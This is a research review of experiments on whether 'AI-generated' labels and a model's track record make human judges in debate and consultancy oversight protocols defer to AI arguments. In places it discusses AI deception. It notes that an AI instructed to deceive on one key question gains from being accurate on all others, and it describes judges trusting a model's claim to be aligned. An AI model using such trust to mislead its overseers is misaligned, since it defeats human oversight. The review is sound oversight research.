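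Skimming would explain why readers rated flawed comments higher when they were labeled as human-written, but not sound ones. A reader who skims misses flaws in bad arguments but has none to miss in good ones. If readers had just liked human authors, they should have rated the sound human comments higher too, and at an average of 3.8 there was room to do so. The result held when the team adjusted for political views and experience with AI, used a method designed for ordered ratings, and excluded the 90 people who couldn't say which label they had seen.

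The instructions are a bigger concern for anyone applying the result to oversight. Before starting, participants read that the study was about arguments that commonly lead to errors in reasoning, along with a short introduction to logical fallacies, so everyone was looking for flaws from the first comment. This may have made readers who saw no label unusually strict, which would give the human label more room to reduce strictness. It may also have hidden a benefit of the AI label if that label works mainly by reminding people to check, because these participants had just been told to check.

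A debate judge's task differs in other ways:

- The comments were short and dealt with topics that the team had screened to be politically and emotionally neutral, such as digital rights and culture. A judge with strong feelings about the question might pay less attention to the author.
- Nobody pointed out the flaws. In a debate, the opponent has every reason to do so, and this could protect judges from the leniency that the human label produced.
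- Participants rated reasoning and did not decide what was true. One of the paper's examples of a fallacy is that evolution must be true because Richard Dawkins, an evolutionary biologist, says so. The reasoning is poor but the conclusion is correct, so a judge who spots the fallacy and rejects the conclusion gets the answer wrong.

In a debate with assigned answers, half the arguments always support the wrong one. For studying such debates, it is therefore less of a problem to use a test in which half the arguments are bad, although Nahar and colleagues worry that this is a larger share than people meet in ordinary life.

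No replication seems to have appeared yet. It is reasonable to take seriously the possibility that a human label can make judges careless, but to expect a smaller effect when someone repeats the experiment with longer arguments and no introduction to fallacies. The AI label did not help judges tell good arguments from bad. The size of that estimate needs less caution because it is already close to zero, but the finding may apply only to people who have been told to look for mistakes.

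### When an AI label made false posts more credible

*Visible sources and invisible risks* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) found a much more harmful effect. This is the paper behind the press release that reported that the label made true posts less credible and false ones more credible. Lin and Zhang took articles in which Chinese experts had debunked rumors about food safety and disease, and used GPT-4 to turn them into short posts in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network. Four posts kept the scientific explanation and four promoted the rumor.

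In the spring of 2024, 433 people in China read all eight posts and rated the credibility of each from 1 to 5. The survey software randomly added a red notice to some of the posts: "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI". Participants knew that some posts would be wrong, but not which ones.

Lin and Zhang's statistical model gives the credibility of each kind of post relative to true posts with the label:

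| | Without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| True posts | +0.21 | 0 |
| False posts | −0.63 | +0.09 |

Readers rated true posts 0.84 points more credible than false ones when the posts had no label. With the label, they could no longer tell the two apart, rating false posts 0.09 points more credible than true ones, a difference that is not statistically significant. The label lowered the credibility of true posts by 0.21 points and raised that of false posts by 0.71, so on average it made posts about 0.25 points more credible.

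Labeled posts received nearly the same rating whether they were true or false, so readers seem to have rated the label and ignored the content. In the earlier model of the judge, this would be the extreme case, in which the judge discounts the evidence completely.

Lin and Zhang suggest instead that the label makes readers think of machines as objective, which helps false claims that sound factual. They suggest it also removes the sense that an accountable expert is explaining something, which hurts true claims. They add that enthusiasm for technology in China may have strengthened the impression of objectivity. These ideas are plausible, but the experiment did not measure whether readers thought the posts were objective or felt the lack of a human expert.

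It did measure general attitudes toward AI, and people with more negative attitudes penalized labeled true posts more heavily. For the posts about food, the label raised the credibility of false claims even among people with strongly negative attitudes, by 0.69 points, compared with about 1.05 points among people with average attitudes.

The main weakness is the small number of posts. With only two false posts on each topic, one oddly worded post could account for a good part of the result. Lin and Zhang found that individual posts made no significant difference, but they acknowledge that eight posts are too few for a powerful check. They had also used a pilot study to select the posts, keeping true ones that scored above 3.5 and false ones that scored between 1.5 and 2.5. This left the false posts' scores plenty of room to rise, but it doesn't explain why the label would raise them, because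 the labeled and unlabeled versions had the same text.

### What could reconcile the two experiments

The two experiments appear to conflict, since the AI label was nearly harmless in one and disastrous in the other. Set side by side, the changes from no label to the AI label go in the same direction:

| Experiment | Sound or true texts | Fallacious or false texts | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
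| Nahar and colleagues | −0.06 | +0.13 | −0.19 |
| Lin and Zhang | −0.21 | +0.71 | −0.92 |

The disagreement is mostly about size. In neither experiment did the AI label help people separate good texts from bad ones.

A third result fits neither row. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested 4,976 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. The AI label made headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written them, though participants did not take "AI-generated" to mean "false". This effect resembles the general suspicion that would not help Anna.

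The most important difference between the fallacy and science-post experiments may be whether readers could check the text themselves. A close reader can find a fallacy in the text, but a reader who doesn't already know whether a certain food causes cancer has to rely on how the post sounds and where it came from. A label should matter more to the second reader, who has less other evidence to use. If this is right, how much a label affects a judge depends on how well the debate protocol works. When debaters reduce a dispute to a step the judge can follow, the judge is in much the same position as the readers of fallacies. But if they trade claims about facts the judge can't look up, such as the commercial prospects of supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, the judge is closer to the readers of science posts.

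Another difference is that Nahar and colleagues' participants had just received an introduction to bad reasoning, while Lin and Zhang's knew only that some of the posts were wrong. That short introduction may have been enough to keep participants' attention on the text. Lin and Zhang's label was also more dramatic, since it said that AI had been "detected", as though the author had tried to hide it.

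The experiments also differed in what readers could compare. In the fallacy experiment, every comment a person read had the same label. In the science-post experiment, labeled and unlabeled posts appeared together, and readers may well have concluded that people wrote the unlabeled ones. If they did, the two experiments really do conflict, because Americans were lenient toward bad arguments they believed were human, while Chinese readers were harsh toward false posts they had reason to think were human. The countries, dates and tasks all differ, so the existing data can't show which is responsible. An experiment that gave the same people both fallacies and false facts, with labels assigned at random, would at least show whether the task matters.

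Until then, the science posts illustrate the worst case, and the fallacy experiment is the better guide to judges who have clear instructions and arguments they can follow. Neither result applies directly to debates between AIs, which often combine reasoning that judges can check with facts they can't.

### Labels and AI judges

Many protocols replace some or all human judges with AI models, which may respond to labels too. Nahar and colleagues gave the same comments to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the label made no significant difference to how the models rated either kind of comment. All three did give sound comments their lowest ratings under the AI label, 0.2 to 0.3 points lower than with no label. Sun and colleagues found a clearer bias in eight models, including the same GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All eight rated identical health answers as more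 trustworthy when the label said a human had written them. This suggests that a model may ignore the author when it checks logic but not when it rates trustworthiness. Labels also seem to affect judgments of taste. Haverals and Martin found that AI judges of literary style still preferred supposedly human passages when the labels were just "Human-authored" and "AI-authored". Other information about the source can bias models as well. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) collected 192,000 ratings from four models. The models' agreement with statements on social and political topics averaged above 90% when the prompt gave no source. It fell in all four when the prompt attributed the statements to "a person from China", and the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner showed the largest drop, about 6 percentage points. Sun and colleagues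 recommend hiding the source from AI judges or controlling what they are told about it. Hiding it is easier with a model than with a person because the operator writes the whole prompt, although a model may still infer the author from the style.

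## Checking for deference to an AI that is usually right

A judge who believes that an AI is usually right has good reason to accept its answers. As in open consultancy, a judge who accepts all of them will be as accurate as the AI. To do better, the judge has to reject more wrong answers than correct ones. Deference therefore shows up in how the judge answers the questions that the AI gets wrong.

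### Questioning a model that is right three times in four

In the first of their two studies, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four two-choice questions each. The topics were contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, so few participants could rely on what they already knew. Participants could question GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked but couldn't search the web. A tutorial explained that the assistant was "right most of the time, but not always", and suggested ways to detect its errors, such as restarting the conversation and rephrasing the question. The team had tested every question on GPT-3.5 beforehand, and gave each person three that it had answered correctly and one that it had answered incorrectly.

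On average, participants gave the model's answer a probability of 0.53 before the conversation and 0.81 after it. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, which was significantly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting the model's answer every time.

Each of the 192 participants saw one question that the model answered wrong, and 72 of them got it right. Given their overall accuracy, participants must have sided with the model about 82% of the time when it was right and 62% of the time when it was wrong. Out of 100 questions, they would have corrected about 9 of the model's 25 mistakes but rejected about 13 of its 75 correct answers, making them less accurate than the model alone.

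Even the 9 corrections overstate how well people checked. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model's answer had changed since the team first asked it, and it argued for the correct answer during the conversation, so a participant could have succeeded by deferring. Another 12 involved slips, prior knowledge, a broken rule or no useful information. In the remaining 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer from several lines of questioning. Those 40 are about one in five of the model's mistakes, and this kind of questioning might not work on a model that is consistent in its errors or good at deceiving.

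Half of the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer, much like a single round of debate. They moved toward the model's own answer by 1.07 in log-odds, compared with 1.60 for the others. Starting from even odds, they would end 74% confident in the model's answer, and the others 83%. The group that read both arguments was also more accurate when the model was wrong, although the team had not planned this comparison.

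Overall accuracy was 73% with the two arguments and 69% without them, not a significant difference. People's probability estimates were worse with the arguments, by a score that penalizes confident mistakes and unconfident correct answers. This model was usually right, and people who defer to it less become less sure of its right answers as well as its wrong ones.

### Research that confirmed the AI's answer

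Participants in the first study had little to check the model against, so the second study gave its participants web access, more time and higher pay. The 106 participants were freelancers who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw an answer and explanation written by GPT-4, again with a warning that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

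The list did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. The model's answers were right 75% of the time. Experts who reviewed the suggestions thought only about 40% of them would help a layperson.

More worryingly, participants became more confident in the AI's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong and even when each correct answer earned them a $15 bonus. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor whatever supports an existing belief. Participants may have become more confident whenever they found support for *any* of the AI's claims.

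In one question, participants had to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". Both options began with the same words, and GPT-4 explained that these mean "At the funeral, I". A participant who looked them up would have found that GPT-4 was right about their meaning, but that wouldn't have helped them choose between the translations.

Ten other people answered the same questions using only the web. They averaged 73%, so seeing the AI's answer brought almost no benefit. Their scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 4 points among those who saw the AI's answer but no list. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, and two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but deference would produce this pattern, since people who adopt the same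 AI's answers end up with similar scores. Seeing the AI's answer may have raised the scores of weak researchers and lowered those of strong ones.

### A more hopeful result, reanalyzed

Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than unaided people or the model alone. This looked like early evidence that simple conversation could work as oversight. Recchia and colleagues later examined the transcripts to see how participants had done it.

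On questions of factual knowledge, longer conversations were associated with worse results. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. In a second dataset from the same team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. On reading comprehension questions, conversation length made no difference.

Longer conversations didn't help, which suggests that cross-examination wasn't exposing the model's errors. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people instead answered the question themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone. In an invented example, a person knows the answers to 20 of 100 two-option questions and has to guess the rest, while the model gets 10 of those 20 right and 60 of the other 80. Alone, the person would score about 60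 and the model 70. If the person answered the 20 and deferred on the 80, they would score 80 without evaluating any arguments.

That advantage disappears once the model also knows the answers to the first 20 questions. It depends on people knowing things the model doesn't, and newer models have fewer such gaps. But the evidence for the strategy is indirect. People probably talk longer about harder questions, which alone could explain why long conversations ended badly.

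### Advisers with a track record

Recchia and colleagues told participants about the model's record in words. Jones and colleagues let participants experience it. In each of their four experiments, the first four conversations gave the adviser a history. A helpful adviser argued for the correct answer every time, a mixed one half the time and an unhelpful one never. In the fifth conversation the adviser always argued against the participant's original answer, and the team recorded whether the participant switched. "Feedback" in the table means that participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. The percentages are the share who switched:

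| Adviser in the last conversation | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: LLM, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: LLM, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: LLM, feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3: LLM, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |
| Experiment 4: LLM, feedback | 90% | 55% | – |
| Experiment 4: human, feedback | 51% | 45% | – |

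The levels differ between experiments partly because the experiments used different kinds of last question. In the first two, it was a question the participant had been unsure about. In the third, it was the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the adviser always argued for a false claim.

People were more likely to follow an adviser that had been right than one that had been wrong, but only when they got feedback. Without feedback, the gap between 38% and 48% is not significant, and in the second experiment an LLM that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The third experiment is the best evidence that feedback caused the difference, because the team assigned feedback at random.

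Participants without feedback did notice some of the errors. In the second experiment, they rated the unhelpful adviser as wrong more often than the helpful one (4.0 compared with 3.0 out of 7). They also resisted false claims better than true ones in the early conversations, which dealt with questions they felt sure about, but this didn't carry over to the last conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been confident enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

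This is a problem for oversight, which people need most on questions where nobody can supply the correct answer afterward. Judges could get feedback on practice questions before moving on to real ones, but the third experiment shows a danger in that too. In the last conversation, the LLM with the helpful record argued for a false answer, and two-thirds of participants gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. They had learned from feedback how far to trust the LLM, but not how to assess its argument. An AI trained or instructed to deceive on one important question would benefit from being accurate on all the others.

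A bad record also did not make people suspect deception in particular. In the first experiment, the unhelpful adviser had been instructed to mislead participants, but those it advised rated this explanation (5.9 out of 7) about as likely as honest errors (5.7).

Judges might still be safe if true answers were easier to argue for, as debate assumes. Jones and colleagues tested this by pooling the conversations in which the adviser's record didn't indicate whether it was right. For participants who were 50% confident in their original answer, an LLM arguing for the truth was only about one percentage point more persuasive than one arguing for a falsehood. At 90% confidence, the advantage was about 17 points, mainly because participants who were confident and correct were hard to talk out of their answers. Most oversight judges will be closer to the 50% group, since their job is to judge questions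 they can't answer themselves.

### Three sources of deference

A judge may accept an AI's answer because it comes from an AI, because the AI has usually been right, or because the argument is convincing. Only the first reason would be an effect of the authorship label, since the other two would apply equally if the judge believed a person was writing. Neither paper cleanly separates the first reason from the other two.

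In Recchia and colleagues' studies, all participants knew that the source was an AI and read that it was usually right, and everyone who consulted it saw its reasoning. No group saw the same answers attributed to a person with the same record. Such a group might have deferred just as much, and much of that deference would have been sensible. A judge who knows nothing about evidence law, but knows that a source is right 75% of the time, should give its answer a 75% probability of being correct.

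Jones and colleagues compared LLMs with people, and participants sided with the LLMs more often (83% compared with 65%). But the instructions called both "an advisor", and their messages differed in length and accuracy. The LLM's messages were about four times as long, with a median of 237 characters compared with 56. When arguing for the correct answer, the LLM made a false statement in about 5% of conversations, compared with 35% for human advisers.

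Participants' guesses about whether their adviser was an AI can't fill the gap. Of those who talked to the LLM, 94% recognized it as an AI. The nine who took it for a human switched more often (89% compared with 69%), but they are too few to show anything. Guesses about the human advisers are more informative, since 53% of their partners thought they were talking to an AI. Human advisers persuaded 51% of the partners who guessed AI and 47% of those who guessed human, and the difference was not significant. This hints that belief about the adviser's identity mattered little, though the comparison has the same weakness as others based on guesses.

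The third experiment does allow a rough estimate of the other two sources. Besides the conversations, it included hints that named an answer without a reason. With feedback, 25% of people followed the hint after a helpful record and 6% after an unhelpful one. Converting all four percentages to log-odds gives the following:

- **Track record:** Changing the record from unhelpful to helpful added about 2.0 in conversations and 1.7 for hints.
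- **Persuasive text:** Replacing the hint with a conversation added about 1.8 after a helpful record and 1.4 after an unhelpful one.

These are much larger than the label effects of 0.28 and 0.67 from the text-preference experiments. The estimates are imprecise, since 6% of a group of about 50 is only three people. Still, a protocol designer worried about deference should probably look first at what judges know about the AI's record and how persuasively it writes.

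Hints also came closest to testing the label without the text, and they were the only advice in these experiments explicitly labeled as coming from an AI. Without feedback, 19% of people switched to the hint after a helpful record and 16% after an unhelpful one, compared with about 3% expected by chance. Some people therefore gave up an answer they were sure of because an AI had named another one. The experiment didn't include a hint labeled as human, so it is unknown whether they would have done the same for one.

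Research on fact-checking suggests that showing people an AI's conclusion causes them to defer to it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people rate whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker scored 87.7% on the full set, but only 60.5% on the 280 sentences it was least sure about, where people working alone scored 71.3%. When people saw the fact-checker's verdict, confidence and explanation on these hard cases, they relied on it too much. When they saw only its search results and quotations, they did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong.

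Both groups used an AI assistant, so the difference can't be due to the assistant being an AI. But this remedy is hard to apply to debate, where every speech argues for a conclusion. Its benefit may also be temporary, because once the raters had more practice, the evidence stopped helping them and the forms of assistance that pushed a conclusion did harm.

Offering more than one answer doesn't necessarily prevent deference. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two leading answers to questions on which it had low confidence. This raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the model's preferred answer was right, but by a nonsignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues got a better result on the model's mistakes when they showed judges an argument for each answer. Judges may therefore need an argument for the alternative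 as well as the alternative itself, though the two studies' tasks and models differed too much to be sure.

### Following advice that one rates poorly

People could give AI-labeled texts lower ratings, as they did in the experiments, and still defer to an AI if ratings and decisions measure different things. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) draws this distinction between trust, which is a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to someone, and reliance, which is acting on their advice. It cites earlier research in which people accepted advice from AI systems despite having reservations about them.

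The clearest demonstration comes from medicine. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with diagnostic advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half of the participants read that it came from an AI and half that it came from an experienced radiologist. This isolates the effect of the label, which neither Recchia and colleagues nor Jones and colleagues did.

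Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower when they thought it came from an AI, while the other physicians' ratings did not differ significantly. But the label had no significant effect on how often either group made the correct diagnosis. Wrong advice sharply reduced accuracy under both labels, and 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians misdiagnosed both of the cases that came with wrong advice.

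The label may still have affected diagnoses. For radiologists, the estimated effect was 0.32 in log-odds with a standard error of 0.24, so the 95% interval reaches almost 0.8 and includes the label effects from the text-preference experiments. It is safer to conclude that the radiologists' lower opinion of AI advice did not protect them from it when it was wrong.

A follow-up with the same materials, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, found nearly the reverse. The label hardly affected the ratings, but physicians diagnosed more accurately when they thought the advice came from an AI. All the advice in this experiment was correct, so following it more often would have raised accuracy. The same willingness to follow it would have done harm if some of it had been wrong. The paper suggests that the rating penalty shrank because physicians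 in the earlier study had seen wrong advice, and people forgive an AI's errors less readily than a person's.

Jones and colleagues also found that participants' ratings of an adviser did not match their decisions to follow it. Participants who learned that their adviser had been wrong four times in a row rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, but 61% still switched to its answer in the last conversation. They had been unsure of their own answer, and the adviser had at least given a reason for its answer.

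This suggests how a real penalty can leave decisions unchanged. Suppose a judge has no idea which answer is right, and an argument written by a person would shift the judge by 2.0 in log-odds, to 88% confidence. If the AI label reduces that shift by 0.67, the judge ends up 79% confident, thinks less of the argument and still accepts it. A penalty changes the decision only if the judge has something to weigh against the argument, such as knowledge of the subject, a way to check it or an opponent's argument.

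*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarizes research in which experts tended to dismiss even good advice from an AI, while novices followed even bad advice. Judges in scalable oversight will be in the novices' position by design. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, though, people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade on those subjects. People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

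Ratings alone can't show whether judges defer to an AI. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), people rated the quality of the same AI-written advice 0.47 standard deviations higher when it was labeled "Expert" than when it had no label. That is a substantial difference in opinion, but it doesn't show whether anyone would have invested differently.

In a debate between two AIs, each argues against the other, and general trust in AI favors neither side. But a judge can still defer to the model if they know, or think they know, which answer it would have given on its own. Recchia and colleagues call this an implicit consultancy effect. Their example is a person evaluating whether a powerful model is telling the truth about being aligned, who is already inclined to believe it because it is so often right about other things. A judge who initially gives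 the model's own answer a 75% chance of being right starts with log-odds of 1.1 in its favor. If that answer is wrong, the opposing debater has to argue better by more than that amount to win.

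## What judges were told in debate experiments

Only an experiment on debate itself can measure how an authorship label affects a debate judge. Researchers have run several debate experiments with human judges since 2023. They wanted to know whether debate works, so they varied the protocol, the debaters or the judges' starting beliefs, but not the authorship label.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared debates between people with debates between copies of GPT-4. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues) used only language models as debaters. Both experiments are now mainly of historical interest because the models they tested argue much less well than current ones. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited judges with strong views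 on COVID-19. Carro and colleagues ran the debates on science and technology, including the one about supersonic aircraft, and had some judges discuss the question in groups afterward.

| Experiment | Who wrote the arguments | What judges saw or knew about the authors | Both human and AI authors? | Label varied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People or GPT-4 | No identities until after the verdict | Yes | No |
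| Khan and colleagues | Language models | A screen with the question, the answers and the transcript | No | No |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | Judges recorded their own AI literacy at the start | No | No |
| Carro and colleagues, debates | Claude Opus 4.5 | The names "Debater 1" and "Debater 2" | No | No |
| Carro and colleagues, group discussions | Other people or two language models | Nothing about what the other members were | Yes | No |

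The last column is the most important. These experiments can show how judges perform under a particular arrangement, but not how they would have performed with a different label. What judges knew or guessed still determines which real protocols the results apply to.

### Judges who could recognize the machine

In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges answered difficult questions about science-fiction stories they hadn't read. The debaters had the story and could quote short passages, which the software highlighted so that judges knew they were genuine. Judges could ask questions after each round and decided when to end the debate. All 19 participants worked for New York University and served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were on its debate team, and six were on the research team.

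With human debaters, judges were right significantly more often in debate (84%) than in consultancy (74%). With GPT-4, they were right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy, neither significantly different from the human figures.

Participants couldn't see who else was in a session until they had filled in a feedback form. Withholding from the judge who or what wrote each argument is called blinding. The form asked participants to guess who the others were, but Michael and colleagues don't report how often the guesses were correct.

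The blinding probably failed in many of the GPT-4 sessions. The team met regularly to improve judging, and the resulting advice includes tactics for AI debaters. These include prompting them like ChatGPT and asking for a summary of the whole story, because a model arguing for the wrong answer might give away the right one. Such advice is useful only to a judge who can tell that the debater is an AI. GPT-4's text also contained clues, such as repeated quotations. In its debates, 35% of the quoted material had already been quoted, compared with 3% in debates between people.

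These tactics suggest that a judge who believes the debater is an AI may ask different questions and so get different answers. An AI label in an interactive protocol could therefore affect what the debaters write as well as how the judge reads it. Experiments with fixed texts cannot detect the effect on what debaters write.

The consultancy results suggest that what judges are told could matter. Judges found the right answer 60% of the time when a human consultant argued for the wrong one, and 87% of the time when GPT-4 did. They did worse, at 74%, when GPT-4 argued for the right answer. Michael and colleagues think that catching GPT-4 in a clumsy lie gave judges a strong signal, while judges never fully stopped doubting it when it was honest. Knowing that the consultant was an AI may have helped judges set traps. But GPT-4 was also a poor liar, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.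 The same traps might not work on a newer model.

Judges' skill varied much more in consultancy with GPT-4 than in the other three arrangements, perhaps because some judges had learned the tactics and others hadn't. However, 76 sessions are too few to measure such variation precisely.

A label could also influence when a judge ends a debate. In a quarter of the human debates that judges got wrong, the judge ended it after one round, before either side could answer the other. A judge who trusts or dismisses AI debaters from the start might do this more often.

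Accuracy alone could miss such changes. Michael and colleagues scored judges with a formula that also takes account of confidence and length:

score = log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

A judge who immediately answers "50%" scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people and −1.20 in debates between copies of GPT-4. So although judges in the GPT-4 debates were right 78% of the time, they would have scored better on average by immediately answering "50%". A label that made judges overconfident could lower this score without changing how often they were right.

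### Fixed transcripts and checked quotations

Khan and colleagues used similar questions about stories. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancy, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the answers. The team recruited 30 judges through an annotation company and kept 21, based on how much they agreed with one another and how well they explained their decisions.

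Some judges questioned the debaters live, while others read a finished transcript. Accuracy in debate was the same either way, so a label experiment can use finished transcripts, which keep the arguments identical under every label. In the transcript version of consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant and a person read the exchange afterward. AI wrote both sides of that exchange, so a label describing only the consultant would have been incomplete.

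Khan and colleagues also told judges to trust only quotations that the software had checked against the story. This may have protected judges from some label effects. A judge who suspects that AI systems make things up can dismiss a debater's summary, but has no reason to dismiss a sentence that the software has found in the story. A judge's opinion of the author should matter less when a protocol relies more on such evidence.

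Carro and colleagues' judges had no such quotations, so a label would probably affect them more than it would affect judges of the story debates.

Michael and colleagues found that judges were 84% accurate with human debaters, and Khan and colleagues found 88% with AI debaters. Comparing these figures can't establish whether judges mind if the debaters are machines. Both teams took their questions from the same collection, but Khan and colleagues had selected their judges, and their software generated 16 versions of each argument and used the one that another model rated most persuasive. Either difference could hide a label effect of several percentage points.

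### Judges with firm opinions

Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 judges, of whom half accepted the mainstream scientific view of COVID-19 and half were skeptical of it. The judges decided whether factual claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. GPT-4o wrote the arguments and could cite reference sources, and judges could ask questions over three rounds. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debates but fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, in 448 consultancies.

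Judges recorded their AI literacy and their first verdict at the start of a session. Being asked about AI just before an exchange may well have made them suspect that an AI was involved. Each judge also completed several sessions, which gave them time to become familiar with GPT-4o's style. The results therefore probably apply better to judges who suspect an AI wrote the arguments than to judges who believe a person did.

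In the consultancy sessions, these judges also often deferred to the consultant. The published figures imply that they ended up agreeing with the consultant in 84% of the sessions in which it was right and 63% of those in which it was wrong. These rates are very close to the 82% and 62% implied by Recchia and colleagues' first study, in which people questioned a different model about different subjects. In 140 of Rahman and colleagues' sessions, the judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, and judges abandoned the right answer in about half of these.

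Having an opponent in a debate seems to give judges some protection against being misled. Judges with mainstream views switched from the right answer to the wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies, compared with 8.6% of debates. If a label made judges more deferential, it would probably do less harm in a debate, where an opponent can point out errors.

### What the newest result implies about labels

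Carro and colleagues collected 507 judgments from people across five experiments. Their main result comes from 92 judges who each read one debate. Before the debate, 38 chose the right statement, and afterward 53 did, an increase in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Another 80 judges took part in consultancy, where accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because judges started at 41.3% accuracy and random guessing would have raised that to about 50%. With only 92 judges, the 95% interval for accuracy after the debate runs from roughly 47% to 68%, so the result was not clearly better than chance.

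The changes in individual judges' answers are more convincing. They suggest that debate helped these judges, but not that consultancy did. In debate, 19 of the 54 judges who started with the wrong statement switched to the right one. Only 4 of the 38 who started with the right statement abandoned it, whereas about 19 would have done so if they had chosen by coin toss. In consultancy, 16 judges switched to the right statement and 18 switched away from it.

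The evidence that debate is better than consultancy is weaker. Final accuracy differed by 8.9 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −6 to 24. The consultancy judges were also more likely to start with the correct general belief about their topic (60%, compared with 51% of the debate judges).

Consultancy raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, while their accuracy stayed about the same. In debate, average confidence rose from 58 to 68.

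What this implies about labels depends on who the judges thought had written the arguments. The screen didn't identify the writer, and the paper doesn't reproduce the study's introductory page, which may have mentioned AI. The instructions prohibited consulting chatbots, which could have made some participants think of AI. The published procedure doesn't include a question about who they thought the writer was.

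If most judges assumed that the debaters were AI systems, the improvement should largely carry over to a protocol that labels them as AI, because judges would learn little from the label. If most assumed that the debaters were people, the label would give them new information. General distrust would still apply to both debaters and could cancel out, but a tendency to discount AI arguments would not cancel out.

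Such a discount would be easiest to see among the 45 judges who began with a false general belief, for example that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Only 9 of them chose the right statement before the debate, and 20 did afterward. The data can't show whether fewer would have chosen it afterward if the arguments had been labeled as AI-generated.

Beliefs about authorship may also have differed between the two protocols. Debate judges read finished texts, while consultancy judges exchanged messages with the model. People who chat with an AI usually realize it. Almost everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment did, even without a label. So more of the consultancy judges may have known they were dealing with an AI. This could have contributed to the difference in results between the protocols, although the lack of an opponent is a simpler explanation.

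### Votes, confidence and hidden AI partners

Carro and colleagues also put judges who had read the same debate into groups of three after the fact and took each group's majority answer. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or from 45.8% to 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence.

Having judges vote might offset some of a label's harm if the label led some of them to distrust AI and others to defer to it, but not if it biased most of them in the same direction.

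Judges were also more accurate when they were more confident. In Carro and colleagues' debate and group experiments taken together, counting only the judges whose confidence was at least 75 raised accuracy from 61.3% to 74.0%. In Khan and colleagues' debates with fixed transcripts, about two-thirds of verdicts had at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right.

However, checking for low confidence may not catch the errors that a label causes, because the human label in Nahar and colleagues' experiment made readers more lenient but no less confident.

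Carro and colleagues deliberately hid authorship in the group discussions. After reading a debate, some judges discussed it in a chat room with other people, and others with two language models. The team gave the models invented demographic profiles and didn't tell participants what they were talking to. Accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% after discussions with people, and from 54.3% to 57.1% after discussions with the models. Neither change was significant, but confidence rose by about 5 points in both groups.

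This compares human and AI partners without a label, so it comes closer to measuring the effect of AI writing than the effect of being told that an AI wrote it. It doesn't isolate the effect of AI writing, though, because the two models each had to defend a different statement. The judge therefore always heard both sides, while a group of people might all have agreed. This arrangement also limits the effect a label could have had, because distrust of AI would have applied to the advocates of both statements, as in a debate between two AI systems.

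### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned authorship labels to the same arguments within an oversight debate. Several come close in one respect or another:

- In Recchia and colleagues' study, some judges read an argument for each answer and knew that an AI had written both, but no group saw the same arguments with a different label.
- Gaube and colleagues randomly labeled right and wrong medical advice as coming from an AI or a radiologist, but no second adviser argued the other side.
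- Nahar and colleagues randomly labeled sound and fallacious comments, but their readers rated the reasoning and did not have to choose between opposing answers.

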